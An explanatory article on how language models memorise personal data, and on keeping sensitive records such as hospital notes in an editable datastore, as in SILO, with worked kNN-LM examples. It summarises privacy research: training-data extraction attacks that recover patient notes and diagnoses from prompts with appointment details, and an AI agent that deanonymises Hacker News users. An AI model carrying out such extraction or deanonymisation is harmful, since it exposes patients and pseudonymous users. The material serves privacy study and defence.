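# Keeping high-risk data out of model weights: nonparametric datastores as a privacy strategy for language models

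## Why personal data in model weights is hard to control

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and what it learns is stored in a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. Some of that text is about identifiable people. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) estimates that the Pile, a public collection of training text, contains about 12.6 million email addresses. A model built for medicine may learn from patients' notes. Once such information is in the weights, nobody has a reliable way to find it, hide it from particular users or remove it. One response is to train the model only on low-risk text and keep the rest in a datastore, a separate, searchable collection that the model consults when it answers and that the operator can edit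 at any time.

### How text becomes weights

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability that a prompt p leads to a particular continuation y₁ … yₙ is therefore a product of single steps:

P(y₁ … yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

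The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If each of fifty tokens has a probability of one half, the whole passage has a probability of less than one in a thousand trillion. It is therefore unusual for a model to reliably produce one specific fifty-token passage.

Training sets the model's weights. The training software takes a passage, checks how much probability the model gave to each actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. It repeats this across all the training text, sometimes several times. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

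The usual score for the result is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text held back from training, so lower is better. It is the inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually occurred. If a two-token text received probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is (1/2 × 1/8)^(−1/2) = 4, the same as if the model had picked at random among four equally likely tokens each time.

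This procedure doesn't separate general knowledge from specific details. A sentence about one patient's lithium dose changes the weights in the same way as a sentence about what lithium is used for.

### Memorisation and how much of it there is

A language model memorises training text when it stores the text in its weights in a form it can reproduce. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, distinguished this from generalisation, which is learning the general patterns behind such text. They trained hundreds of models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models memorised until they reached that capacity, and with still more data they memorised individual texts less. If the figure carried over to a model of nine billion parameters, the model could memorise about four gigabytes,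 which is tiny compared with a web-scale corpus but not compared with one hospital's notes.

Language models memorise their training data unevenly. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists the conditions that raise measured memorisation: duplicated text, rare or unique sequences, larger models and longer prompts.

Memorisation is hard to measure because a capable model can complete a stock phrase without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compared training text with similar text that the model could not have been trained on. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training corpus, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its December 2023 cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage, had it generate the most probable token at every step, and checked whether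 the next 50 tokens matched exactly. The match rate was 0.74% for the training passages and 0.04% for the newer ones, which gives the false-positive rate. The false positives came from a single newer passage that proved to be contaminated with training text. When only 10 tokens had to match, the rates rose to 7.54% and 1.84%, so predictable text accounted for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation.

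A model may have memorised a passage even if attempts to extract it fail. Cooper and colleagues also measured the probabilities that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages throughout *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author as the baseline. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel had higher probabilities than anything in the later book's own prose, but only 12.3% would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Someone simply sampling from the model would therefore be unlikely to extract most of what it had memorised.

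How much this matters for privacy is in dispute. Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a policy brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that memorisation is rare, concentrates in duplicated and formulaic text, and has declined in newer models. Even the best-known early extraction study, on OpenAI's GPT-2, confirmed only 604 verbatim extractions among more than 600,000 outputs, though this is a minimum because the researchers could count only what they could verify. Similarly, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that Gemma 3, a family of Google models, reproduced long passages at a much lower rate than its predecessors, and that an automated detector flagged no personal information in the memorised outputs.

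Ordinary use also leaks less training data than a deliberate attack. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) prompted three open models with everyday sentences and, as an attack, with the openings of training documents. They then checked every output against the full training corpora. The models produced long outputs copied whole from a training document at most 3 times in 10,000 when given everyday sentences, compared with 14 to 52 times in 10,000 when given document openings. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as they did under attack, though most of the copied text was licences, code and templates.

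These results concern general text, and Stout concedes that such tests do not settle whether a determined questioner could extract sensitive details. Researchers have extracted more when they targeted those details. Subramani and colleagues took 483 verified email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile and prompted models with up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. Pythia-6.9B, an open research model from 2023, completed 13.6% of them exactly, and a version with 160 million parameters completed 2.7%. Developers of some later corpora have filtered out such strings, so these rates may not hold for newer models.

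### The hospital's notes

The risk is greatest when a developer trains a model on a small set of sensitive records. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers clinicians' questions from its patients' notes. The most direct approach is to continue training an existing model on those notes.

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices, then tested how much a person could extract with different amounts of prior knowledge. When the prompt contained only a patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children, just 4.8% of the generated text matched the patient's notes, and the model's statements about sensitive diagnoses were near chance. When the prompt contained the details in an appointment reminder (the patient's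 name and birth date, the visit date, the provider and the practice), 95.9% of the generated notes included at least one run of 30 tokens copied from that patient's records, on average from 2.81 different notes.

The model also leaked diagnoses. Its output separated patients with and without a recorded abortion with a score of 0.91, and patients with and without HIV with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To rule out lucky guesses, Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on matched patients whose notes were not in the training data. Across six diagnoses, the score was on average 0.22 higher for patients whose notes were in the training data.

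Much of the copied text was harmless. Template phrases made up 36% of the memorised tokens, and 45% of the memorised stretches also occurred in other patients' notes. The set-up also made leakage more likely: the notes still contained names, every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, the model went through the data three times in training, and it had not been tuned into a chat assistant. The study gives good evidence that this kind of leak can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often it would.

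A second case suggests that the problem is not limited to one model. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and the models regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information. In separate tests on medical corpora, up to 87% of what models had memorised survived later training on other tasks. Li and colleagues also point out that hospitals want some memorisation, such as accurate recall of clinical guidelines, so suppressing all of it would be a poor solution.

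### Why one record cannot be found or switched off

A patient's record has a specific location in a database, but a memorised paragraph is not stored at any one point in a model's weights. According to earlier work summarised in *Guess or Recall?* (2025), reproducing the paragraph depends on many triggers spread through the preceding text, and the model fills the gaps between them with its general knowledge of language.

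Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested whether memorised text can be removed from a model by finding the neurons responsible and switching them off. They trained small models on 20,000 simple children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times, so that the models memorised the repeated ones. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. One of their two methods removed the random strings well and with little damage. Both methods did worse on the natural stories, leaving memorised text behind or harming the model's general ability. They also proved that, for a simplified network, standard training does not arrive at a solution that keeps memorised text separate from general skill. Clinical notes are mostly ordinary prose with a few arbitrary strings, such as record numbers, so they are probably closer to the natural stories,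 which were harder to remove.

Removing memorised data in bulk is more feasible than removing a single record. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes a way to make a model recite less of its training data overall by deleting certain directions in the space of weights. But the directions tied to single memorised examples differ from one example to the next, so a method that works on average is of little help to a hospital that must remove one named patient.

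Access to personal data is also hard to restrict once a model has been trained on it. A hospital may give the treating team access to psychiatric notes and deny it to the billing office, but training discards those permissions, and everyone queries the same weights. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) concludes that only people entitled to read the whole dataset could safely use a model trained on it, and in a large hospital there may be nobody with that access. Permissions also change whenever a nurse moves to another ward, but this doesn't update the weights.

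The usual remedies help only partly. Developers can filter the corpus before training, but detectors make mistakes, and the model learns less about whatever they remove. They can train with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit any one person's influence and usually makes the model somewhat worse. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data after training, but it can damage the model or leave traces of the data. Output filters block text they recognise as sensitive but leave it in the weights.

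### Moving the notes to a datastore

The datastore strategy is based on the assumption that data stays in a model's weights permanently once the model has trained on it. The best-known version comes from *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023), in which a model was trained on low-risk text and used a datastore of high-risk text only when making predictions. The risk labels refer mainly to copyright and licences, though in the paper's hospital example the risk is to patients' privacy. Leaving out the high-risk text altogether would have weakened the model. A SILO model trained on public-domain text and permissively licensed software and data had a perplexity of 19.0 on hospital notes (lower is better), against 13.1 for a Pythia model of similar size with a much broader training mix.

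Under this strategy, the hospital trains its model on text that reveals nothing about its patients and loads the notes into the store. In a common design, an encoder model turns each stored passage into an embedding, a vector of numbers that is close to the vectors of similar texts. When a clinician asks which anticoagulant a patient takes, the system computes a vector for the question, finds the closest stored passages and uses them to form the answer. If the hospital deletes a note from the store, the system can no longer use it in later answers, and the hospital doesn't have to retrain any model.

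Many commercial systems already keep some data outside the weights for convenience. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude store memories of past conversations this way, and assistants and agents also fetch text from uploaded documents and the web. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries donated by 80 ChatGPT users. They estimated that 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and that 35% of the participants had health information saved. These shares are approximate because an AI model did the labelling and agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. Users can review and delete these entries, but no one can review or delete a sentence in the weights.

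Keeping clinical notes out of training keeps their text out of the model's weights, but it doesn't settle who can learn what the notes say from the system's answers, or whether the hospital can erase them. A system that retrieves a psychiatric note for the treating doctor will also retrieve it for the billing clerk unless something checks who is asking. A note that users can no longer reach may still be on a disk or in a backup.

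## Dividing text between the model and the datastore

A developer who wants to keep risky text out of a model's weights first needs a rule for identifying it. If harmless text ends up in the datastore, the developer can still train on it later, but training on risky text is a nearly permanent mistake. Min and colleagues therefore gave SILO a strict rule. The model trains on text only if its source clearly states a permissive licence, and all other text may enter only the datastore. This rule is about copyright risk and handles privacy risk much less well.

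### Sorting by licence

Min and colleagues used the rule to build the Open License Corpus, 228 billion tokens of mostly English text from 17 sources that they picked by hand. They sorted text into four classes:

- Public-domain text carries no copyright restrictions, either because the copyright has expired, as with Shakespeare's plays, or because the author has waived it.
- Permissive software licences, such as MIT, Apache and BSD, allow almost any use, usually on condition that copies include the licence.
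- Attribution licences, such as Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY), allow reuse if the user credits the author. It is unclear what credit would mean for a language model. On one reading, every output would need a list of the sources that contributed most to it.
- Everything else counts as high-risk for copyright. This includes non-commercial licences, code without a clear licence and web pages of uncertain status.

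Developers differ in how much copyright risk they will accept, so Min and colleagues made three training mixes, each adding one class to the mix before it. The table compares them with the Pile, the less selective corpus used to train the Pythia models.

| | Public domain | + software licences | + attribution licences | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (billions) | 31.4 | 99.6 | 228.3 | 331.9 |
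| Law | 86% | 27% | 12% | 9% |
| Code | 0% | 59% | 26% | 10% |
| Science | 4% | 1% | 31% | 26% |
| Books | 9% | 3% | 1% | 14% |
| Conversation | 0% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Wikipedia | 0% | 0% | 16% | 4% |
| Unverified web pages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The mixes' narrow range is a bigger problem than their size. The largest has about two thirds as many tokens as the Pile. But law dominates the first mix, code dominates the second, and even the third has no general web pages and hardly any news or recent books.

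People also disagree about which text carries too much copyright risk to train on. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that comments from Hacker News, a technology forum, have no open licence, although Min and colleagues had classed them as MIT-licensed. They also warn of "license laundering", in which someone who doesn't own a text redistributes it under an open licence. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch-first training set, rejects "share-alike" licences, which require derivative works to carry the same terms, because a trained model may count as a derivative work. All the attribution text in SILO's corpus is listed under a share-alike licence, so this rule would remove 56% of the corpus.

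### What the model loses

To measure how much the rule weakens a model without a datastore, Min and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each mix. They tested these three models and Pythia-1.4B, which took a similar amount of computation to train, on 14 kinds of text. The table shows the perplexity (lower is better) for seven of them and the average for all 14.

| | Public domain | + software licences | + attribution licences | Pythia-1.4B |
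|---|---|---|---|---|
| US court opinions | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| GitHub code | 13.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia | 28.9 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| News | 34.0 | 23.3 | 21.2 | 12.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 81.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 22.9 |
| Enron emails | 18.6 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| MIMIC-III clinical notes | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 13.1 |
| Average of all 14 | 29.1 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

The models did about as well as Pythia on text like their own training data and much worse on other text. Min and colleagues checked this by measuring how many words and word pairs each kind of text shared with the closest part of their corpus. The overlap averaged 17%, compared with 28% for the Pile's training text. For the model trained on the second mix, the correlation between overlap and the relative gap to Pythia was −0.72, so the gap tended to be larger where the overlap was smaller. Overlap accounts for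 about half of the variation in the gap (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The amount of training text probably matters too. When Min and colleagues removed the source code from the second mix, perplexity on validation emails rose from 14.3 to 18.5, even though code has little in common with email.

Two of the test sets are private in origin, and the results on them differ. The Enron emails are the internal mail of an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Pythia's perplexity on them is about half that of the best SILO model, but the comparison favors Pythia because its training data, the Pile, contains other emails from the same collection. Adding 129 billion tokens of attribution-licensed text to the second mix didn't improve SILO's perplexity on the emails, presumably because almost none of that text resembles office mail.

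MIMIC-III is a collection of hospital notes with the patients' identifiers masked, and the Pile doesn't include it. On these notes, the attribution-licensed text closed about 60% of the gap between the second mix and Pythia, probably because it includes some 70 billion tokens from research papers, which share a vocabulary with clinical notes. Min and colleagues left the masked identifiers out of the scoring, so these figures measure how well the models predict clinical prose, not information about a particular patient.

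A hospital that trains a model only on open text would start with one that handles medical language tolerably but handles the style of the hospital's internal documents badly. Adding a datastore recovers most of the lost prediction quality on average.

### Openly licensed training since SILO

Much more open text has become available since 2023. Kandpal and colleagues released the Common Pile, 7.6 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, about nine times the size of SILO's corpus. They accept share-alike licences but exclude text written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

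To compare corpora fairly, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat the one trained on SILO's corpus on every benchmark, and beat the one trained on the original Pile on all but two. FineWeb, a corpus of unlicensed web text, gave the best results on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model led on two tests of academic knowledge and trailed on tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile has too little text of the kind found in personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport.

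They also trained two full-scale models, called Comma, with seven billion parameters each. *Comma v0.1-2T*, the version trained on two trillion tokens, averages 57.4 on 11 benchmarks, according to its model card. Llama 2, a Meta model with the same size and token budget, scored 55.8, and DeepSeekLLM scored 58.8. Comma leads Llama 2 because of two coding tests. On the other nine benchmarks, Llama 2 averages 62.1 and Comma 60.6. Llama 2 and DeepSeekLLM were already old in 2025, and Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests.

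Comma's developers had to repeat their data to reach two trillion tokens, using some sources up to 16 times. Repetition makes models memorise more, so a shortage of open text can cause a privacy problem if the repeated sources contain personal details.

The contents of a corpus seem to matter more than its licences. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on nine datasets, with the same recipe and 300 billion tokens each. The model trained on filtered Common Pile data scored 0.50 on average over 11 tasks, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages of mixed licence, scored 0.57. But the model trained on MixtureVitae, a corpus assembled mostly from permissive sources, scored 0.56. MixtureVitae adds government works and a large amount of synthetic maths, code and instruction data to openly licensed text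 (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025, *MixtureVitae*). It nearly matched FineWeb-Edu because of two tasks that reward exposure to instruction-style text, and on the other nine FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59.

Small models have improved the most. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma 1.8B, which was trained entirely on Common Pile text and did best among the open models of its size in the paper's comparison. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.78-billion-parameter model from the start on instructions, reasoning problems and similar material instead of web pages. Its latest version averages 77.8 on seven English benchmarks, against 77.1 for Qwen 3.5 9B, a model five times its size.

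Mimir's scores on individual tests matter more for the datastore strategy than its average. It scored 88.8 on DROP, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a given passage, compared with 82.1 for Qwen. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 67.4 to Qwen's 79.5. A model that reads well but knows less suits a system that looks up its facts. Mimir's training data include large collections of benchmark-style tasks, however, which may have raised its scores.

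Gemma 4, a Google model, generated or repaired much of Mimir's data. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues treat the results as permissible, an assumption that Kandpal and colleagues refused to make. Two audits found that Mimir had memorised a negligible amount, which is reassuring about copying but doesn't settle whether generated text can pass on personal details that Gemma 4 had memorised.

### Why a licence is a poor guide to privacy

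SILO's rule divides text by copyright status, which concerns the author, whereas privacy concerns the people a text describes, who are often not its authors and may never have seen it. Under this rule, the model trains on a public-domain court decision even if it names a witness, describes an injury or recounts a custody dispute, while a copyrighted novel stays in the datastore even if it doesn't mention a single real person. Protecting privacy would require the opposite placement. The rule does put hospital notes in the datastore, but only because they have no open licence.

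Min and colleagues acknowledge that they did not filter personal information out of the Open License Corpus and that parts of the corpus may pose privacy risks, but they do not estimate how much personal information it contains. Such information is most likely to appear in the 27 billion tokens of public-domain legal text, drawn partly from a collection of more than 6.5 million American court decisions, and in the 5.9 billion tokens of conversation from Hacker News and from chat channels about the Ubuntu operating system. MixtureVitae, a later corpus, takes its law data and some of its news from the Open License Corpus.

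Text can identify someone even after a filter has removed every name from it, and pseudonyms protect forum users less than they used to. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, summarised the comments of 338 Hacker News users, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person in 25 cases, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had all publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were easier to find than most. In a second test, which used research interviews with 33 scientists whose identities had been partly redacted, the agent appeared to identify 9 of them.

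### What a privacy rule would need

Developers who screen training text for privacy usually start with strings that have a fixed format. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the Common Pile with placeholders. This is worth doing because researchers have extracted these three kinds of string from models trained on the original Pile. But pattern matching misses an email address written out as "first initial last name at gmail dot com", an example from *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022). It also misses any diagnosis or family quarrel described in ordinary prose.

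Brown and colleagues argue that better detectors would solve only part of the problem, because whether information is private depends on its context. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, in which the proper use of information depends on its subject, sender, recipient and type, and on the terms on which the sender shared it. Changing any of these may violate privacy. A developer who posts a phone number on a software project's page expects calls about the software, and may not expect a language model to recite the number to strangers. Much of this context is missing from the text, so even a human reader couldn't reliably tell which information is private.

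Context also changes over time. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of files about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing. Their findings then became public, but their source's identity had to stay secret. A developer who divided the journalists' messages between the model and the datastore only once, at training time, would later have been wrong about some of them.

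Private information is also hard to separate out because it can appear in text written by other people. In one example from Brown and colleagues, Alice tells Bob about her divorce. Deleting all of Alice's messages doesn't remove the secret, because Bob's reply asks about custody of the children. Deleting the whole conversation doesn't remove it either, because Bob has also told Charlie. In a real case from the Enron emails, an employee sent a colleague his wife's social security number to set up insurance. The wife wrote none of the text and didn't work for the company.

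Consent also has limits in such cases. The Enron employee could have agreed to the use of his own emails, but his consent would not have covered his wife. Brown and colleagues conclude that everyone who shares a secret would have to consent together, which is rarely practical. They also conclude that few people could judge the risk, since specialists are still working out how much models leak.

They propose training only on text that its authors explicitly meant for the public, which excludes much of what anyone can read online. They argue from examples and give no error rates, so their paper can't establish how often a detector fails. The technology has also improved since 2022. A model that can identify a forum user from stray remarks could presumably help a developer find those remarks before training, though it would still lack context that nobody wrote down.

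Whether a text was meant to be public is a clearer test than its licence, but some cases are still hard. A court intends its decisions to be public, while a witness named in one may have had no choice. Nguyen and colleagues used a cruder rule for part of MixtureVitae and removed English Wikipedia's biographies of living people, partly to stop models from memorising facts about them. This rule removes even a head of government's public record, and it leaves in information about people named in the dataset's legal texts.

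Since no detector can settle these cases, it is safer to sort text by source and send doubtful sources to the datastore. A hospital can do this fairly easily by putting everything from its patient record system in the datastore, so nobody has to decide whether a particular sentence is sensitive. These records still need access controls in the datastore.

The harder decisions concern the public text in the base model's training data, which another organisation has usually chosen. Suppose a hospital patient sued a surgeon, and the published judgment describes the operation. The hospital can delete the patient's notes from its datastore on request, but it can't remove what the model may have memorised from the judgment.

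## How the model uses the datastore when it predicts

Text in a datastore affects an answer only if the system finds it and feeds it into the prediction. Min and colleagues tested SILO with two ways of doing this, neither of which changes the model's weights. A kNN-LM finds stored contexts that resemble the text so far and raises the probability of the tokens that followed them. Retrieval in context finds a relevant passage and adds it to the model's prompt.

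### Building a kNN-LM store

"kNN" stands for "k nearest neighbours", the k stored items most similar to a query. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Generalization through Memorization*. To build the store, the operator runs a text collection through a trained model once and saves an entry for every token. The entry's key is an embedding of the text leading up to the token, and its value is the token itself. The sentence "The patient takes warfarin daily" produces one entry linking "The patient takes" to "warfarin" and another linking "The patient takes warfarin" to "daily", among others.

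The language model also serves as the encoder. It computes a series of internal vectors while making each prediction, and the software saves one of them as the key. The choice of vector affects how well the model predicts. In Khandelwal and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia text, perplexity was 18.0 without a datastore, 17.1 with keys from the model's final output, and 16.1 with keys from a slightly earlier step in the last layer.

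Building a store takes much less computation than training because the model processes the text only once and doesn't adjust its weights. Khandelwal and colleagues indexed 103 million entries in about two hours on a single processor. The values, read in order, reproduce the original text, so the store is not anonymous, and a hospital would have to protect it as carefully as the notes.

### From neighbours to a prediction

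To predict the next token, the system encodes the text so far, finds the k nearest keys and gives each one a weight that shrinks as its distance from the query grows. It then adds up the weights for each possible next token. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, give the standard formula. If neighbour i lies at distance dᵢ and T is a setting called the temperature, the datastore's probability for token y is:

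P_store(y) = (sum of exp(−dᵢ/T) over the neighbours followed by y) ÷ (sum of exp(−dᵢ/T) over all k neighbours)

A token that followed none of the neighbours gets a probability of zero from the store. The system therefore mixes this result with the model's own prediction, using a fixed share s for the datastore:

P(y) = s × P_store(y) + (1 − s) × P_model(y)

Papers usually call the mixing weight λ, but they attach it to different terms. Khandelwal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues use λ for the datastore's share, and the SILO paper's formula uses it for the model's share. The λ values listed in the SILO paper make more sense as the datastore's share, though, because they are highest (0.7) for hospital notes and news, where the datastore helped a great deal, and lowest (0.2) for code and books, where it changed perplexity least. Anyone reproducing the results should check which convention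 the software follows.

The datastore's best share of the prediction depends on how closely the stored text resembles the model's training text. Khandelwal and colleagues got the best results with a share of 0.25 when the datastore held the model's own training text, and 0.65 when it held a different kind of text. Under the privacy strategy, the datastore holds text the model was not trained on, so the best share is likely to be large.

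A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the nearest few neighbours, and a high one spreads it more evenly. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found that tuning the temperature was crucial to the method's success. Min and colleagues chose the temperature and k separately for each kind of text. For hospital notes, they used a temperature of 15 and 1,024 neighbours.

### A worked example

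Suppose the hospital's assistant has written "To prevent a stroke, the patient takes" and must choose the next token. For simplicity, each drug name is one token, the system retrieves three neighbours and the temperature is 1.

| Stored context | Distance | Next token | exp(−distance) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | warfarin | 0.368 | 70.5% |
| B | 2 | aspirin | 0.135 | 26.0% |
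| C | 4 | warfarin | 0.018 | 3.5% |

The datastore's probability is 0.74 for "warfarin" (A and C together) and 0.26 for "aspirin". The model alone would give "warfarin" 0.05 and "aspirin" 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens. If the datastore's share is 0.3, the mixture is:

- warfarin: 0.3 × 0.74 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.257
- aspirin: 0.3 × 0.26 + 0.7 × 0.20 ≈ 0.218

The store has changed the most probable drug from aspirin to warfarin. With a share of 0.7, which Min and colleagues apparently used for hospital notes, the probabilities would be about 0.533 and 0.242.

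Suppose the hospital deletes record A. Only B and C remain, and B is much closer, so it now has 88% of the weight.

| | Model alone | With A, B and C | After deleting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| warfarin | 0.050 | 0.257 | 0.071 |
| aspirin | 0.200 | 0.218 | 0.404 |

### Tracing and removing a record

The operator can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much each source contributed to a probability. Before the deletion, record A supplied about 82% of the probability of "warfarin", record C supplied 4%, and the model's weights supplied the remaining 14%. Nobody can trace the weights' share to particular training documents in the same way.

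In one example from Min and colleagues, SILO has to continue an Enron email that has just given the first name "Tana". The closest stored context is from another email in which "Tana" is followed by "Jones", which is also the correct continuation here. The operator can see exactly which email supplied the surname. But the system still passes a name from a stored email into its output, so being able to trace text doesn't necessarily keep it secret.

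Tracing is messier at full scale. Min and colleagues used 1,024 neighbours per token for the hospital notes, so a single word can have hundreds of small contributors. For Amazon reviews, they used 32,768 neighbours.

Removal is also exact in the sense that a deleted entry contributes nothing to later predictions, though its data may still be in the index files. But deleting an entry does not remove information that another note repeats. In the worked example, record C still points to "warfarin" after A is deleted. Deleting A also doesn't return the system to the model's own prediction. The datastore keeps its share of 0.3 and divides it among the remaining neighbours, which nearly doubles the probability of "aspirin". In a larger store, the search would also replace A with the next nearest context. If the patient does take warfarin, the assistant is now more likely to name the wrong drug,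 and nothing in the output shows that a record is missing.

Even when nothing has been deleted, a kNN-LM can use one patient's notes to predict text about another, because it searches for similar wording and its formula doesn't require the neighbours to come from the same patient's notes. A hospital that wants facts about one patient would have to restrict the search to that patient's records.

Min and colleagues also tested removal with the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured how well SILO predicted each book when the store contained the other six, and again when it contained none of them. The average perplexity was 12.9 with the other books and 16.5 without them, close to the model's 17.4 with no store.

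### Retrieval in context

Retrieval in context works with passages instead of single tokens. The operator first cuts the collection into blocks. Min and colleagues used blocks of 1,024 tokens, each starting 512 tokens after the one before. Because the blocks overlap, a sentence cut off at the edge of one usually appears whole in the next. Most sentences are also stored in two blocks, so someone deleting a sentence has to remove it from both.

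Min and colleagues then ranked the blocks against the query using BM25, a long-established formula for keyword search. A block scores higher if it contains more of the query's words, and rare words count for more than common ones. Each repeat of a word adds less to the score, and the formula corrects for length so that long blocks don't rank higher just because they contain more words. BM25 is good at finding exact strings such as a drug name or a record number, but a search for "blood thinner" will miss a note that only mentions "warfarin".

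Embedding search, which compares the query's vector with one vector per block, can find that note, but it can miss exact strings that keyword search would catch. Some systems therefore combine the two. Min and colleagues chose BM25 because it had outperformed embedding search for this purpose in earlier work.

Finally, the software puts the best block into the prompt, ahead of the user's text, and the model predicts as usual. In the notation of the first section, the model computes P(y | b, x) instead of P(y | x), where x is the user's text and b is the block. At the hospital, the prompt might contain the patient's last cardiology note followed by the clinician's question.

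Min and colleagues found that running the model separately on each of the ten best blocks and averaging the predictions reduced perplexity on news from 14.8 to 13.5, but took about ten times as long. Putting two half-length blocks in one prompt raised perplexity to 17.0. SILO is a small model that wasn't trained to use retrieved passages, so this last result isn't a reason to avoid giving a current assistant multiple passages.

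### How the two methods differ

A kNN-LM changes the output directly by giving the datastore a fixed share of every prediction, even when the model's own prediction differs. Retrieval in context changes the model's input instead, and the model may ignore or misread the retrieved passage. However, a capable model can draw inferences from a retrieved passage that a kNN-LM can't. If a note says that the patient stopped warfarin in March and started apixaban in April, a capable model can work out which drug the patient takes now. A kNN-LM only counts which words followed similar phrases, so older notes may well outweigh the recent one.

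This difference also affects attribution. With retrieval in context, the operator can record which passage went into the prompt, but this doesn't prove the answer came from that passage, because the model may have relied on its weights instead. With a kNN-LM, the operator can calculate exactly how much each retrieved datastore entry contributed to a prediction.

The methods also require different kinds of access to the model. A kNN-LM needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token and, in its standard form, the internal vectors that serve as keys. Retrieval in context only requires sending a prompt, so it works with a commercial model accessed over the internet. The hospital would then send extracts from its notes to another company with each question, even though none of the text enters the weights. The hospital could avoid this by running the model on its own machines.

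### Searching a billion vectors

The simplest way to find the nearest vectors is to compare the query with every vector in the store. SILO's largest kNN-LM stores contain 1.024 billion vectors of 2,048 numbers each, so one search would take about two trillion multiplications, and a kNN-LM searches for every token. According to *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), which describes Meta's widely used search software, no exact method is faster than this for vectors with so many dimensions. Large systems therefore use approximate search, which examines only the most promising part of the store and sometimes misses a true neighbour. The usual measure of its accuracy is recall, the fraction of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds.

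A kNN-LM can tolerate some missed neighbours. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* found that approximate search gave better predictions than exact search, possibly because the errors stop the system from relying too heavily on particular stored examples. Retrieval in context has less room for error because it uses only a few passages. If the search misses the one note that mentions a penicillin allergy, the other passages may not make up for it.

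SILO's index groups similar vectors into clusters. Each cluster has a central point, and a search compares the query with the central points first, then with the vectors in the nearest few clusters. Douze and colleagues give a formula for the number of comparisons when N vectors are divided evenly among K clusters and the search visits P of them:

comparisons = K + P × N/K

Min and colleagues divided the datastore into 4,096 clusters and normally searched eight, so each query needed about 2 million comparisons (4,096 + 8 × 250,000) instead of 1.024 billion. They took the number of clusters from Khandelwal and colleagues, whose main datastore was a tenth of the size. By the same formula, about 90,000 clusters would have reduced the work to about 181,000 comparisons, although the search would have had to visit more clusters to find the same neighbours. The method can therefore run faster than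 SILO did.

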